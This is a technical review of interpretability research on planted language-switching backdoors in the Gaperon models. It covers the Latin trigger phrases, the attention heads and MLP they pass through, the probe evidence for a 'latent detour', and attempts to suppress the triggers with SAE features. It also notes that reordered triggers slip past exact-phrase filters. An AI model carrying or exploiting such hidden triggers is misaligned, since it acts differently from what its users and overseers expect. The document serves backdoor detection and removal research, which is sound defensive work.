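| Trigger and its target language | 8B | 0.33 to 0.43 | 5 or 6 |
| Two natural languages | 8B | 0.33 to 0.66 | 5 to 8 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 1B | 0.18 | 3 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 24B | 0.43 | 6 |

Chance can't explain this overlap. Two random sets of ten from the smallest model's 512 heads would share 10 × 10/512, or about 0.2 heads, on average. They would share three or more only about six times in 10,000, and even less often in the larger models. This comparison somewhat overstates how surprising the overlap is, since the high-scoring heads of both kinds lie mostly in the later layers. But even if both sets come only from the top third of Gaperon-8B's layers, which has about 340 heads, the expected overlap is only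 0.3 heads, compared with the five or six observed.

In Gaperon-8B, any two of French, German, Italian and Spanish share five to eight of their top ten heads, so most of these heads are for output language in general rather than for French. Lasnier and colleagues point out that the Italian and Spanish results also show that the poisoning did not create these heads. French overlaps less with the other three languages than they do with one another, perhaps because the large amount of French training data allowed the models to develop some heads specialised in French.

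Disabling the shared heads to remove the French trigger may therefore harm the model's Italian and Spanish as well as its French.

The two triggers also share heads with each other, and larger models have more of these shared heads. In Gaperon-8B, head 26 in layer 17 and head 17 in layer 27 are among the heads that stand out for both triggers. Lasnier and colleagues interpret this trend as a sign that larger models concentrate trigger processing in a common set of components. The trend could easily be due to chance, because there is only one model at each size and the results for the French trigger at 1B are noisy.

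### Shared heads and shared representations

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "co-opt the model's existing language components" instead of forming their own circuits. The number of shared heads supports the claim that the triggers use existing components, but the trigger and ordinary French may still have different representations, because a single head can carry several signals.

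In Gaperon-8B, each attention head outputs a vector of 128 entries, which the model then maps into the residual stream. A vector of that size can easily hold a trigger signal and a French signal at right angles to each other. Suppose that, in two of those dimensions, a head's output were (1, 0) after the trigger and (0, 1) in French text, and that later layers turned both into French words. The head would appear in both top tens, but an edit could delete one signal without affecting the other.

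Lasnier and colleagues found evidence against this possibility. In each model, they took the head with the strongest overlap, averaged its output after each of the two triggers and in ordinary French and German contexts, and compared the directions of the four averages. The cosine similarity between a trigger and its own language was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in Gaperon-1B, where it was 0.13. Across languages, for example between the French trigger and ordinary German, the similarities were closer to zero.

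Comparing languages helps show whether the high cosines come from a constant output that a head might add whatever the input. A large constant would make all of the head's average outputs similar, so cosines would be high between languages too. But the French and German outputs point in different directions, so the similarity between a trigger and its language must come mostly from the language. This difference also makes these heads unlikely to be all-purpose output heads that would rank high for any change in the next token.

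The cosine for French in Gaperon-8B, the combination that researchers have studied most, is 0.37. Two random vectors with 128 entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√128, or 0.09, so 0.37 is well above chance. In Gaperon-1B, the smallest model, a head's output has only 64 entries and the typical random value is about 0.125, so the observed 0.13 is no evidence of a shared direction. For that model's French trigger, one head could still be carrying two unrelated signals.

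Even at 8B, the head's output for the trigger differs substantially from its average output for ordinary French. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.37, and its square, about 14%, is the share of each vector's squared length that lies along the other. Deleting the trigger's direction from this head's output would therefore leave about 86% of the squared length of the ordinary French vector. At a cosine of 0.80, the highest in the study, only 36% would remain.

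This may make the trigger easier to remove at 8B, depending on which part of its output causes the language switch. If later layers respond to the 14% that resembles ordinary French, an edit that protects French would also preserve the trigger. The trigger could be removed without harming French if those layers respond to the other 86%. The cosine doesn't show which part causes the switch. Testing this would require deleting each part separately and checking whether the model still switches.

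The dissimilar part might be more useful for detection. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for unusual activity in components whose ordinary function they know, instead of searching for hidden circuits. For a language head, defenders could check whether its output differs from its usual French output, at least where the cosine is low. The monitor would still need testing on translation requests, because no context in this study contained English text with a legitimate reason to continue in French.

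Lasnier and colleagues included only one head per model in the cosine comparison, and they chose it for its overlap. The other shared heads could well be less similar. The researchers do report that the cosines and the Jaccard indices rise and fall together, but three models and two triggers give only six cases to compare.

### Where in the network the overlap lies

The measure is also a problem, because both rankings score a head by how much it raises the probability of the first token in the target language. Any head that helps produce French words will score well in both, whatever caused the model to write in French. Two computations could stay separate for most of the network, join near the output, and still give the same top ten heads.

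The cosines don't resolve this objection. If two signals from the same late head both raise the probability of French tokens, we would expect them to point in somewhat similar directions, since the same layers follow. In Gaperon-8B the most-shared head is in layer 27 of 32. A similarity there is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French have begun to merge by that layer, but it doesn't show whether they have merged by layer 10.

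Lasnier and colleagues' own results suggest that the models initially process the trigger separately from the output language. In another experiment, they again compared real and fake triggers, but patched whole layers at each trigger token, using activations from the matching prompt instead of averages. The information that distinguishes a real trigger from a fake one gathered at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of Gaperon-8B's depth, or by about the fourth layer. In Gaperon-24B, this took the first four to seven of 40 layers. Across all the models, the usual range was 7.5% to 25% of the depth.

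The German trigger in Gaperon-1B was an exception. Its signal first appeared at the end of the first Latin word and moved to the end of the phrase only around layer 12 of 16. Lasnier and colleagues think an induction head may have copied it there. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern in the text and copy what followed it.

The models recognise the trigger in their first few layers, but the top ten heads are mostly near the last layers. In Gaperon-8B, most of the high-scoring trigger heads are in the upper third of the layers. The heads that recognise the trigger are probably missing from the top ten because each has too small an effect. Kulumba and colleagues found that no single early head accounts for more than about 3% of the French trigger's effect. Ranking heads individually favours a few strong heads over many weak ones, even if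 the weak ones together are just as important.

The overlap of three to six heads out of ten was measured among the heads that most strongly affect the first word in the new language, where some sharing was to be expected. It doesn't cover the parts of the model that recognise the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues' probes classified the triggered activations in the middle layers as English, which also suggests that the trigger and output-language signals combine in later layers.

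However, the overlap is more than a product of the measure, which explains why the shared heads are late ones but doesn't require there to be as many as six. The two experiments also prompted French in quite different ways, one with a context of up to 100 French words and the other with three Latin words after an English text. The same heads responded to both, with similar outputs at the two larger sizes. This would be expected if the models had a common signal for the output language that either kind of input could set.

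Lasnier and colleagues used shuffled rankings as a baseline, which shows only that random heads hardly ever coincide. A more demanding control would have compared the top ten heads for French with the top ten for some unrelated change, such as a switch from prose to computer code. If that overlap were also four or five heads, the result for the triggers would be much less interesting. Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that the number of heads compared is another weakness, since a cutoff of ten may not suit every model. The index also ignores how strong each head's effect is, so the strongest head counts the same as the tenth.

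### Switching off the shared heads

Patching shows that a head can push the model towards French, but not that the model depends on that head. To test this, Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, beginning with one and adding more, and measured the change in perplexity. They did this for prompts with the trigger and for prompts with a context in the target language. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

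Removing the shared heads raised perplexity on German in all three models, with and without the trigger, so it damages ordinary German as well as triggered German. The rise was much larger in Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-24B than in Gaperon-8B, and Lasnier and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the difference.

For French, switching off the shared heads made almost no difference in the two larger models. Only Gaperon-1B showed a noticeable effect.

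Lasnier and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy. Because the models were trained on so much French, they probably have several pathways for controlling French output, and the remaining ones compensate when a few heads are removed. This would reconcile the French ablation result with the patching result. Suppose a model writes French whenever the total signal for French is at least 1, and three heads each supply 1 in a French run. Patching any one of them into an English run is enough to produce French, so each gets a high score. Removing one from a French run leaves a total of 2, so the model still writes French. German might have only one such head, so removing it would reduce the total to 0 and stop the model from writing German.

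But the amount of French data can't be the whole explanation. Gaperon-1B was trained on over a trillion French tokens and still showed an effect. Gaperon-24B showed almost none, even though it was trained on less than 0.8 trillion French tokens, if French made up at most 39% of its two trillion training tokens. Model size presumably matters too, since a model with 1,280 heads has room for more duplicates than one with 512.

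Another possible explanation besides redundancy is that a handful of attention heads may not matter much in Gaperon-8B, since Kulumba and colleagues found that much of the French trigger's effect passes through the MLP in the last layer. If the model has spare French heads, switching off more and more of them should at some point cause a sudden rise in perplexity, whereas the rise should stay small for much longer if the heads matter little.

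Using perplexity also makes the French result hard to interpret. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token of the true continuation, given the true tokens before it. After a few French words, the model would carry on in French even if the trigger had stopped working. If Lasnier and colleagues averaged over the whole continuation, a trigger that failed at the first word might hardly change the average. A better measure would be the share of prompts on which the model switches language by itself, which Godey and colleagues used when they first tested the triggers.

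The German result has the same uncertainty. Higher perplexity after the German trigger could mean that the model went back to English, which is what a defender wants, or that it still switched to German but wrote it less well.

The ablations seem discouraging for removing the trigger safely in either language. In the two larger models, removing the shared heads harmed both the trigger and the language in German, and harmed neither in French. The spare pathways that protect ordinary French appear to protect triggered French too, so redundancy doesn't help the defender much. Switching off more heads until the trigger failed might also disable the spare pathways that ordinary French relies on.

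But Lasnier and colleagues selected these heads because they were important to both the trigger and its target language, so they were also the heads least likely to separate the two cleanly. In the 8B model, five or six of each trigger's top ten heads are also in the top ten for its target language, and the other four or five are not. Switching off only those four or five would be a fairer test of whether the trigger can be removed without harming the language. It might fail because, as noted above, early recognition of the trigger is spread over many weak heads outside any top ten. In that case, the better target would be the last token of the trigger, where the outputs of those weak heads combine.

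## The path of the French trigger through Gaperon-8B

Kulumba and colleagues traced how the nine-token French trigger leads Gaperon-8B to produce its first French word. They describe a three-phase circuit. First, attention heads in the lower layers gather information about the trigger at the last position of the prompt. The resulting signal then passes through the middle layers at that position. Finally, the MLP in the last layer (layer 31, counting from 0) converts the signal into logits for French words.

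The middle phase matters most for removal. Kulumba and colleagues argue that the trigger signal there is orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French, which would make it a promising place to remove the trigger without harming the model's French. Their evidence for this claim is weaker than their evidence for the other two phases.

### Measuring the switch to French

Most of the experiments add the trigger to the end of 100 English prompts from the pretraining data. The measure is again the logit difference between typical French and typical English tokens at the last position. Its median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. A logit difference of x corresponds to a probability ratio of eˣ, so a typical French token is about 245 times as likely as a typical English one with the trigger and about half as likely without it.

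In the corrupt run, random noise replaces the trigger's embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the model. The median then drops to −0.9. Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupt and clean runs that a restored component closes. Restoring the output of the last MLP, for example, closed about 62% of it. On these medians, that would be a rise from −0.9 to about +3.1:

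recovery = 100 × (3.1 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9) ≈ 62%

Kulumba and colleagues also run the opposite experiment, in which they start with a working trigger and corrupt one component. Here they report 100 minus the recovery, which they call mitigation. At 100% mitigation, the logit difference falls to its value in the corrupt run, and above 100%, it falls below that value.

### Six orders of three words

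Gaperon's developers planted the three Latin words in one order, but the model responds to all six.

| Order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat (original) | 98.9% |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6% |
| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4% |
| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4% |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2% |
| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus (reversed) | 69.8% |

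The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, the median logit difference was −0.5, and only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. They suggest that the model first assembles the tokens into words and then adds up the three words' contributions at the last position. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the words should hardly matter.

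The drop for the reversed phrase needs a separate explanation. Kulumba and colleagues think reversing the phrase may put the words in positions that later heads are not adapted to. But "Magnificat" also comes first in an order that works 96.4% of the time, and "Nocturnus" comes last in another. Only the reversed phrase has both words in those positions, so perhaps each causes a small loss and together they stop the switch on many prompts.

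A filter that looks for the exact phrase would therefore miss five other working triggers. Anyone who tests a removal method only on the original order could miss them too.

### How the trigger reaches the last position

Kulumba and colleagues tested at which layer the last position receives the trigger by restoring that position's clean residual stream in a corrupt run, one layer at a time. Recovery at each layer shows how much of the trigger has arrived by then. It was close to zero in the earliest layers and rose through layers 3 to 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was almost complete from layer 0. The information is therefore in the tokens from the start, and attention has to move it to the last position.

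Many attention heads contribute to this effect. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the strongest recovered only 2% to 3% of the effect. The top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the trigger tokens were shuffled, all 128 heads had effects near zero, so these heads respond to the tokens in order, not just to their presence. In layers 3 and 4, the last position attended most to the last four trigger tokens.

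To disable the trigger here, a defender would have to change dozens of attention heads, each of which probably has other uses. The last token position after layer 7 is a simpler target because it already holds the heads' combined output.

Another experiment by Kulumba and colleagues complicates this account. They blocked attention to the trigger tokens in different sets of layers. When the block started at layer 0, the logit difference stayed deeply negative however many higher layers they included. The block also stops the trigger tokens from attending to one another, so layer 0 may be where the model begins to assemble the words. Blocking only the highest layers had no effect, but the signal gradually weakened as they extended the block down to layer 17. Some information from the trigger tokens therefore seems to reach the last position well after layer 7.

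Patching also suggests that layer 17 matters. Restoring the layer's attention output recovered 22% of the trigger's effect, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. However, neither setting that output to zero nor switching off the layer's heads individually reduced the effect much. Kulumba and colleagues say the layer's role is unclear.

### The signal in the middle layers

Apart from the attention in layer 17, no component between layers 8 and 30 seems to strengthen the signal. Restoring any one MLP in this range made recovery negative, typically between −5% and −20%. The experiment inserts an output from the clean run among activations from the corrupt run, and this mismatch alone can lower the score, so these MLPs don't necessarily suppress French. The signal can still reach the top of the model without being strengthened, because later layers don't overwrite it.

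Kulumba and colleagues then tested whether this signal resembles ordinary French. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on 30 pairs of French and English sentences and applied it to the last position of triggered prompts. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the probes gave French a probability near zero, and this returned to about 1 only at the last layer. The same probes classified ordinary French sentences as French at every layer. Small nonlinear classifiers also failed to detect the trigger. But corrupting the last position in any of these layers stopped the switch, so the signal was present and the switch depended on it.

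Kulumba and colleagues infer from this that the trigger signal moves into a subspace at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. They call this a latent detour.

### Whether the signal is orthogonal to French

A probe can classify an activation as English even if the trigger signal points partly towards French rather than at right angles to it. Suppose the probe's score is −10 for an English prompt and the trigger adds 4 in the French direction. The score rises to −6, and the probability of French rises from 0.005% to 0.25%. Both probabilities would look like zero on a graph, and the probe would still classify the activation as English.

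Kulumba and colleagues also tried to measure the angle more directly. For each sentence pair, they subtracted the English activation from the French one, then averaged the 30 differences to get a French direction. The differences agreed well with one another only in layers 0 to 5. The direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is hardest to see, and they write, "There is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to." They nevertheless present orthogonality as a finding in their abstract. They base their argument for the circuit on the patching experiments, which don't depend on this direction.

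The direction may be unstable simply because 30 pairs are too few. Suppose each difference consists of a shared French direction plus independent noise, and ρ is the average cosine between two differences. The average of n differences then has a cosine with the true French direction of about

√(nρ / (nρ + 1 − ρ))

Pairs can agree poorly even when there is a stable direction that a larger sample would reveal. If ρ is 0.1, individual pairs hardly agree, but the average of 30 pairs has a cosine of 0.88 with the true direction. If ρ is 0.01, the cosine is only 0.48 with 30 pairs but would be 0.99 with 5,000.

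The probes also have too little data. With 60 sentences and 4,096 entries per activation, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many directions would separate them equally well, and the one the probe finds may have little to do with how the model uses French.

Studies of other models suggest that French has a stable direction. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes for five languages on 5,000 sentences each. Accuracy on French averaged about 95% across layers in five of their six models and 85% in the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports stable directions for most language pairs in Qwen3-4B, although many pairs are only partly separated. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*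 (2026) found that Portuguese, Spanish and French translations of the same sentences formed separate clusters at every layer, though somewhat less clearly in the middle layers. If Gaperon is similar, a larger set of sentences would make it possible to measure the angle between the trigger and French directions in the layers where it matters.

It is also unclear what the probes learned to recognise. In their training sentences, the text and its natural continuation were always in the same language. In a triggered prompt, the text is English and the continuation is French. A probe that had learned to identify the language of the text so far would correctly output "English", and that output would provide no information about how the model represents the upcoming switch to French.

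Kulumba and colleagues did not run the probes on ordinary requests to translate an English sentence into French, which would be a useful comparison because there too the text is English and the output French. Evidence from models without backdoors suggests the result might have been similar. The smallest model Qian and Scherrer studied defaults to English in its middle layers and selects another language about 70% of the way up. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined the answers that two models' intermediate layers would give during translation. Correct answers in the middle layers were mostly in a language other than the target, and the target language became markedly more common only around the last four layers.

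This may depend on how multilingual the model is. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) also finds that the language signal is clearest in late layers, but that Apertus-8B, one of the more multilingual models, shifts towards the target language earlier. Gaperon, with its large share of French training data, might do the same. If it doesn't, the English reading in its middle layers may be a normal stage in any switch from English to French, in which case it wouldn't be evidence that the trigger takes its own route.

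The probe results suggest that an auditor who trained similar probes on ordinary French and English text, then monitored layers 17 to 26, would get no warning from a triggered prompt. The results don't establish the angle between the trigger's direction and the direction for French, so a defender can't use them to predict how much of its French the model would keep if someone deleted the trigger's direction.

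### The last MLP

The MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect of any component. Restoring its output recovered 62% (standard deviation 8 points), almost three times as much as restoring the attention in layer 17. Kulumba and colleagues add the two figures to get about 84% and attribute the rest to smaller contributions and interactions. But the figures may overlap, because what layer 17 adds to the residual stream can affect the output through the last MLP. The 62% is best read as the part of the French scores that this MLP produces using information from earlier in the model.

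They also say that the last MLP processes the trigger and ordinary French "indiscriminately". This is plausible, since every activation has to pass through that MLP and the probes classify the triggered prompts as French by the end. But the patching experiments covered only triggered and shuffled prompts. Ordinary French sentences served only as a reference for the probes and directions. An MLP has thousands of neurons, and the trigger could rely on different ones than ordinary French does. Patching the same MLP neuron by neuron between French and English contexts would show how many neurons the trigger and ordinary French share.

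### Stopping the trigger at the last position

To test whether the switch depends on the last position, Kulumba and colleagues took a triggered run and replaced the residual stream at that position with the one from the corrupt run, one layer at a time. This stopped the switch whichever layer they replaced. Mitigation exceeded 100% when they used Gaussian noise as the corruption. When they used a gentler method, replacing the trigger with common English words, mitigation was around 95% at the three layers they tested (5, 15 and 31).

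At the top of the network, the result would hold for any behaviour, because the model computes the next token from the last position alone. The result is more informative at lower layers. An edit at layer 5 leaves the first eight trigger tokens intact, so later heads could in principle gather the trigger from them again, but they evidently don't do so enough to restore French. From layer 28 upwards, corrupting the first eight tokens together had almost no effect, while also corrupting the ninth raised mitigation to about 108%.

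Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck. This helps a defender, who has no second route to find and block. But the experiment replaces the whole vector, which also contains information about the sentence and what should come next. Replacing the vector in a natural French prompt would disrupt the next word too. The experiment therefore locates the trigger but doesn't separate it from the other information in the vector.

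This may be why the edited model sometimes wrote nonsense, which happened with both methods of corruption. Kulumba and colleagues say that measuring the damage to natural French would need a new benchmark, and they leave open whether the two directions can be separated.

The logit difference also covers only the first token after the trigger. The model predicts each later token from a new position, so an edit confined to the first position might not prevent a switch to French a few words later. Identifying the language of whole continuations would show whether this happens.

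### Why the choice of corruption matters

Patching experiments often use Gaussian noise to destroy information, but the noise can destroy more than intended. Kulumba and colleagues read ten outputs from their noise-corrupted prompts and found repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in six of them. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts with neutral words, drawn at random from 50 common words such as "the" and "of".

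| Measurement | Gaussian noise | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Median logit difference in the corrupt run | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Recovery from the last position at layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Recovery from the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31 | within about 3 points of neutral words | within about 3 points of noise |
| Mitigation from corrupting the last position | over 100% | about 95% |

Zhang and Nanda (2023) had already described this problem in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, where they compared adding noise with swapping in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other, and restoring the heads that guide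 them repaired only part of the damage. When a name was swapped instead, restoring the same heads repaired all of it. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise can break the mechanism under study, and they recommend swapping words where possible.

The result also depends on the strength of the noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that a model may still give the original answer if the noise is slightly weaker. Gaperon-8B still favoured French on at least one noise-corrupted prompt.

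Mitigation percentages don't show which method removes the trigger more thoroughly, because each method has its own baseline. On the medians in the table, 108% mitigation with noise leaves a logit difference of about −1.4, while 95% with neutral words leaves about −2.0, which is more strongly English. The right target for a defender is −0.7, the median for the same kind of prompt without any trigger. An edit that removed only the trigger would restore that value and leave the text coherent.

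The difference at layer 3 affects the account of when the circuit assembles the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise at the other trigger positions disrupts the heads in layers 4 to 7, which blocks the restored signal. Neutral words let the signal through but contain no trigger information, so the 47% must come from what the last position already holds at layer 3. The trigger would then be about half assembled by that layer, earlier than the steep rise at layers 4 and 5 suggests. Kulumba and colleagues say that this rise doesn't depend on the corruption method, which is hard to reconcile with the 47%. Earlier assembly fits better with the results of Lasnier and colleagues, who used fake Latin triggers instead of noise and found that the signal had formed by about layer 4.

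Fake triggers would also suit the removal experiment. An activation from the same prompt with a harmless Latin phrase in place of the trigger should contain everything the model needs to continue in English, so any remaining nonsense would be evidence that the edit itself did damage. This would be useful only as a test, because a defender who could find and replace the trigger in each prompt would not need to edit the activations.

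### Shared heads and separate signals

In Gaperon-8B, Lasnier and colleagues found that five of the ten strongest heads for the French trigger are also among the ten strongest for ordinary French. This overlap is compatible with a separate trigger signal in the middle layers, because the three heads that stand out in both rankings, one in layer 27 and two in layer 30, come after the layers where the probes classify triggered prompts as English. The trigger signal may stay separate as far as layer 26, join the ordinary French signal through these heads, and reach the French tokens through the last MLP.

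The evidence for this route is stronger near the output. Both studies place recognition of the trigger in the lower layers and its conversion into French near the output, where it shares at least some heads and the final matrix with ordinary French. The only evidence for the layers between comes from probes, and Lasnier and colleagues did not compare the trigger's signal with that of ordinary French in those layers.

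The two teams disagree about which late components matter. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the last MLP and write that no component in layers 8 to 30 contributes positively. That statement conflicts with their own figure of 22% for layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues also found a head that responds to both triggers. It also rules out a positive contribution from the three shared heads in layers 27 and 30. Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so their results could not have included the last MLP.

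Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Lasnier and colleagues used the log probability of one French token, which rises whenever its competitors become less likely. Suppose a French token has a logit of 0, an English one 2 and a Latin one 5. A head that lowers the Latin logit to 2 raises the log probability of the French token by 2.3 but leaves the difference between French and English at −2, so Kulumba's measure would miss it. But this can't fully explain the shared heads, because they also scored highly when Lasnier and colleagues compared French with English contexts, without any Latin.

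Another possible reason is that Kulumba and colleagues patched each layer's attention output as a whole and report tests of individual heads only for layers 3 to 6 and layer 17. If one head in layer 27 pushes towards French and others push away from it, the layer's total effect could be close to zero. Patching the three shared heads one at a time and measuring the logit difference would be a simple check. Measuring how much the last MLP's output changes when those heads are missing would also be useful.

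How late an edit could still separate the trigger from French depends on where the model combines the two. If the heads in layer 27 already combine them, the edit has to come before that layer, but if only the last MLP does, it could come as late as layer 30. In either case, a defender could edit layers 8 to 26. This range includes layer 15, where Antoun and colleagues suppressed the trigger by removing selected SAE features from the last position instead of replacing the whole vector.

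## Splitting the trigger into sparse features in Gaperon

To remove less than the whole vector, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon's activations, looked for features that were active on triggered prompts, and set only those to zero. In their best run on Gaperon-8B, the share of triggered prompts that continued in French fell from 82% to 3%. For the German trigger, the share fell from 92% to zero.

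This is strong evidence of suppression. It is much weaker evidence of preservation, because every prompt in the ablation test contained a trigger.

### The autoencoders

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths h, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

h = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = b + W_d h

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the second line is the weighted sum of directions described earlier. The function σ sets weak responses to zero. Because the two matrices are separate, the pattern that activates a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds.

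For most of their SAEs, Antoun and colleagues used a σ called JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) proposed as a remedy for two faults of the ordinary ReLU. Suppose the encoder's raw readings for a feature are 0.2 on an input where the feature is absent and 3 where it is present. A ReLU leaves both numbers as they are, so the feature looks slightly active where it shouldn't. Subtracting 0.5 first removes the false reading but shrinks the true one to 2.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 returns 0 and 3. Training then minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features, known as L0:

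‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaperon-8B at three sites in layers 15 and 26: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. Each SAE had 32,768 or 131,072 features and was trained on 4 billion tokens, some from one of Gaperon's pretraining mixtures and some from a version of that mixture enriched with triggered text. They also tried Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features in advance. They then trained residual-stream SAEs at almost every layer of the 1B and 8B models. ALMAnaCH, the Inria team that built Gaperon, released SAEs for layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model as *Gaperon Scope*.

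### Translation requests as a control

To find features specific to the trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 passages of pretraining text that contained no trigger. They treated each feature as a detector that flags an input whenever the feature is active. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really contain the trigger, recall is the share of triggered inputs that the feature flags, and F1 combines them:

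F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature scores 1 only if it is active on every triggered prompt and on no control.

The translation requests matter most because, like the triggered prompts, they lead from English text to output in another language. Suppose a feature were active on all 5,000 triggered prompts, 4,000 translation requests and none of the pretraining passages. Its F1 would be 1 if the translation requests were left out, but including them would lower its precision to 5,000/9,000, or 56%, and its F1 to 0.71.

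Even so, a high F1 is fairly easy to achieve. Antoun and colleagues measured activity on triggered prompts at the trigger's last token, and their translation templates all end in a colon. A feature that only recognised the end of "Magnificat" would separate the two groups perfectly, even if it played no part in the switch to French. Made-up Latin phrases, like those Lasnier and colleagues used, would have been a harder control.

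### Detectors and causal handles

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output, and argues that earlier attempts at steering gave poor results because researchers had picked the first kind. Antoun and colleagues make a similar distinction between features that detect the trigger, which have a high F1, and features that causally affect the model's behavior.

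The tokens a feature makes more likely don't reliably show which kind of feature it is. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can affect where the model attends without corresponding to any recognisable token. Antoun and colleagues therefore intervened on the features directly.

In the steering test, they took 100 English prompts of 32 tokens without a trigger, added one feature's direction at one of four strengths, and let the model write up to 64 tokens. A program called fastText then identified the continuation's language. In the ablation test, they added the trigger to the same 100 prompts and replaced the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, once with all features intact and once with the selected features set to zero. The drop due to ablation is the difference between these two conditions in the share of French (or German) continuations.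 If the reconstruction alone stopped the switch, they treated the run as invalid, since no trigger effect was left to remove.

An edit that only delayed the switch by a few words would probably fail this test, but it could pass a test based on the logit difference that Kulumba and colleagues used.

The selected features were not all good detectors. Antoun and colleagues took every feature with an F1 above 0.05, up to ten. This threshold is so low that a feature active on every input would qualify, with an F1 of 2 × 5,000/(2 × 5,000 + 110,000), or 0.083, if each control counts once. Even so, few features qualified. For the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, there were 80 across 31 layers, an average of between two and three per layer.

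### Control at layer 15

The clearest results come from JumpReLU SAEs trained on the enriched text at layer 15. Antoun and colleagues trained four SAEs at each site in that layer, and the table gives the best value among the four.

| Trigger | Site | F1 | Target language after steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
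| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream control the output.

The failure at the other two sites is unsurprising because most of the trigger's signal has already reached the last position by layer 7, and deleting a feature from the attention or MLP output at layer 15 leaves that signal in place. The attention feature may be responding to a trigger already detected ten layers earlier, so the comparison doesn't show that attention features in general merely detect the trigger. Removing features from several attention layers at once, between layers 3 and 7, would be a better test.

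With only 100 prompts, the French drop of 79 points has a 95% confidence interval of 70 to 87 points, and the steering rate of 89% has an interval of 81% to 94%. These intervals don't account for picking the best of several runs. Lucky selection can't explain effects this large, but how often they recur still matters, and the individual residual-stream SAEs differ widely.

| Dictionary size | Sparsity setting | Trigger | Target language after reconstruction | After ablation | English after ablation | Target language after steering |
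|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | French | 82% | 3% | 89% | 89% |
| 131,072 | 1 | French | 89% | 28% | 47% | 4% |
| 32,768 | 5 | French | 0% | invalid | – | 1% |
| 131,072 | 5 | French | 0% | invalid | – | 1% |
| 32,768 | 1 | German | 92% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 131,072 | 1 | German | 92% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 5 | German | 11% | invalid | – | 0% |
| 131,072 | 5 | German | 33% | invalid | – | 0% |

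Only one of the four SAEs contained a feature that could turn clean prompts into French. In the larger dictionary with the same sparsity setting, the success rate of steering reached only 4%. Suppression was more robust, at least for German, where it eliminated the payload in both valid runs.

Ablating the French features in the larger dictionary may also have caused damage that the drop in French alone doesn't show. After ablation, fastText classified 28% of continuations as French, 47% as English, and the remaining quarter as neither. That quarter could be in a third language or could be gibberish, since fastText has to assign a language even to nonsense.

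### One feature for two triggers

In the best SAE, feature 11807 is the top detector for both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. In each of the other three residual-stream SAEs at layer 15, the best detector for the French trigger also detects the German trigger almost perfectly. The top MLP features, however, differ between the two triggers in all four SAEs.

The two phrases share no words and end in different tokens, so feature 11807 can't simply be detecting one token. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the larger model, Gaperon-8B, has a reusable component for detecting triggers. They found features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers in 13 of its 27 eligible layers and in none of the 10 eligible layers of Gaperon-1B. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the triggers' attention heads overlapped more in larger models, though both results come from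 the same few models.

The feature may instead respond to any capitalised Latin phrase after English text, since both triggers fit that description and neither kind of control does. Running the SAE on fake triggers would show whether this is the case. If feature 11807 were also active on those, it would still be useful for intervening on the triggers, but ablating it might affect how the model treats Latin names and quotations.

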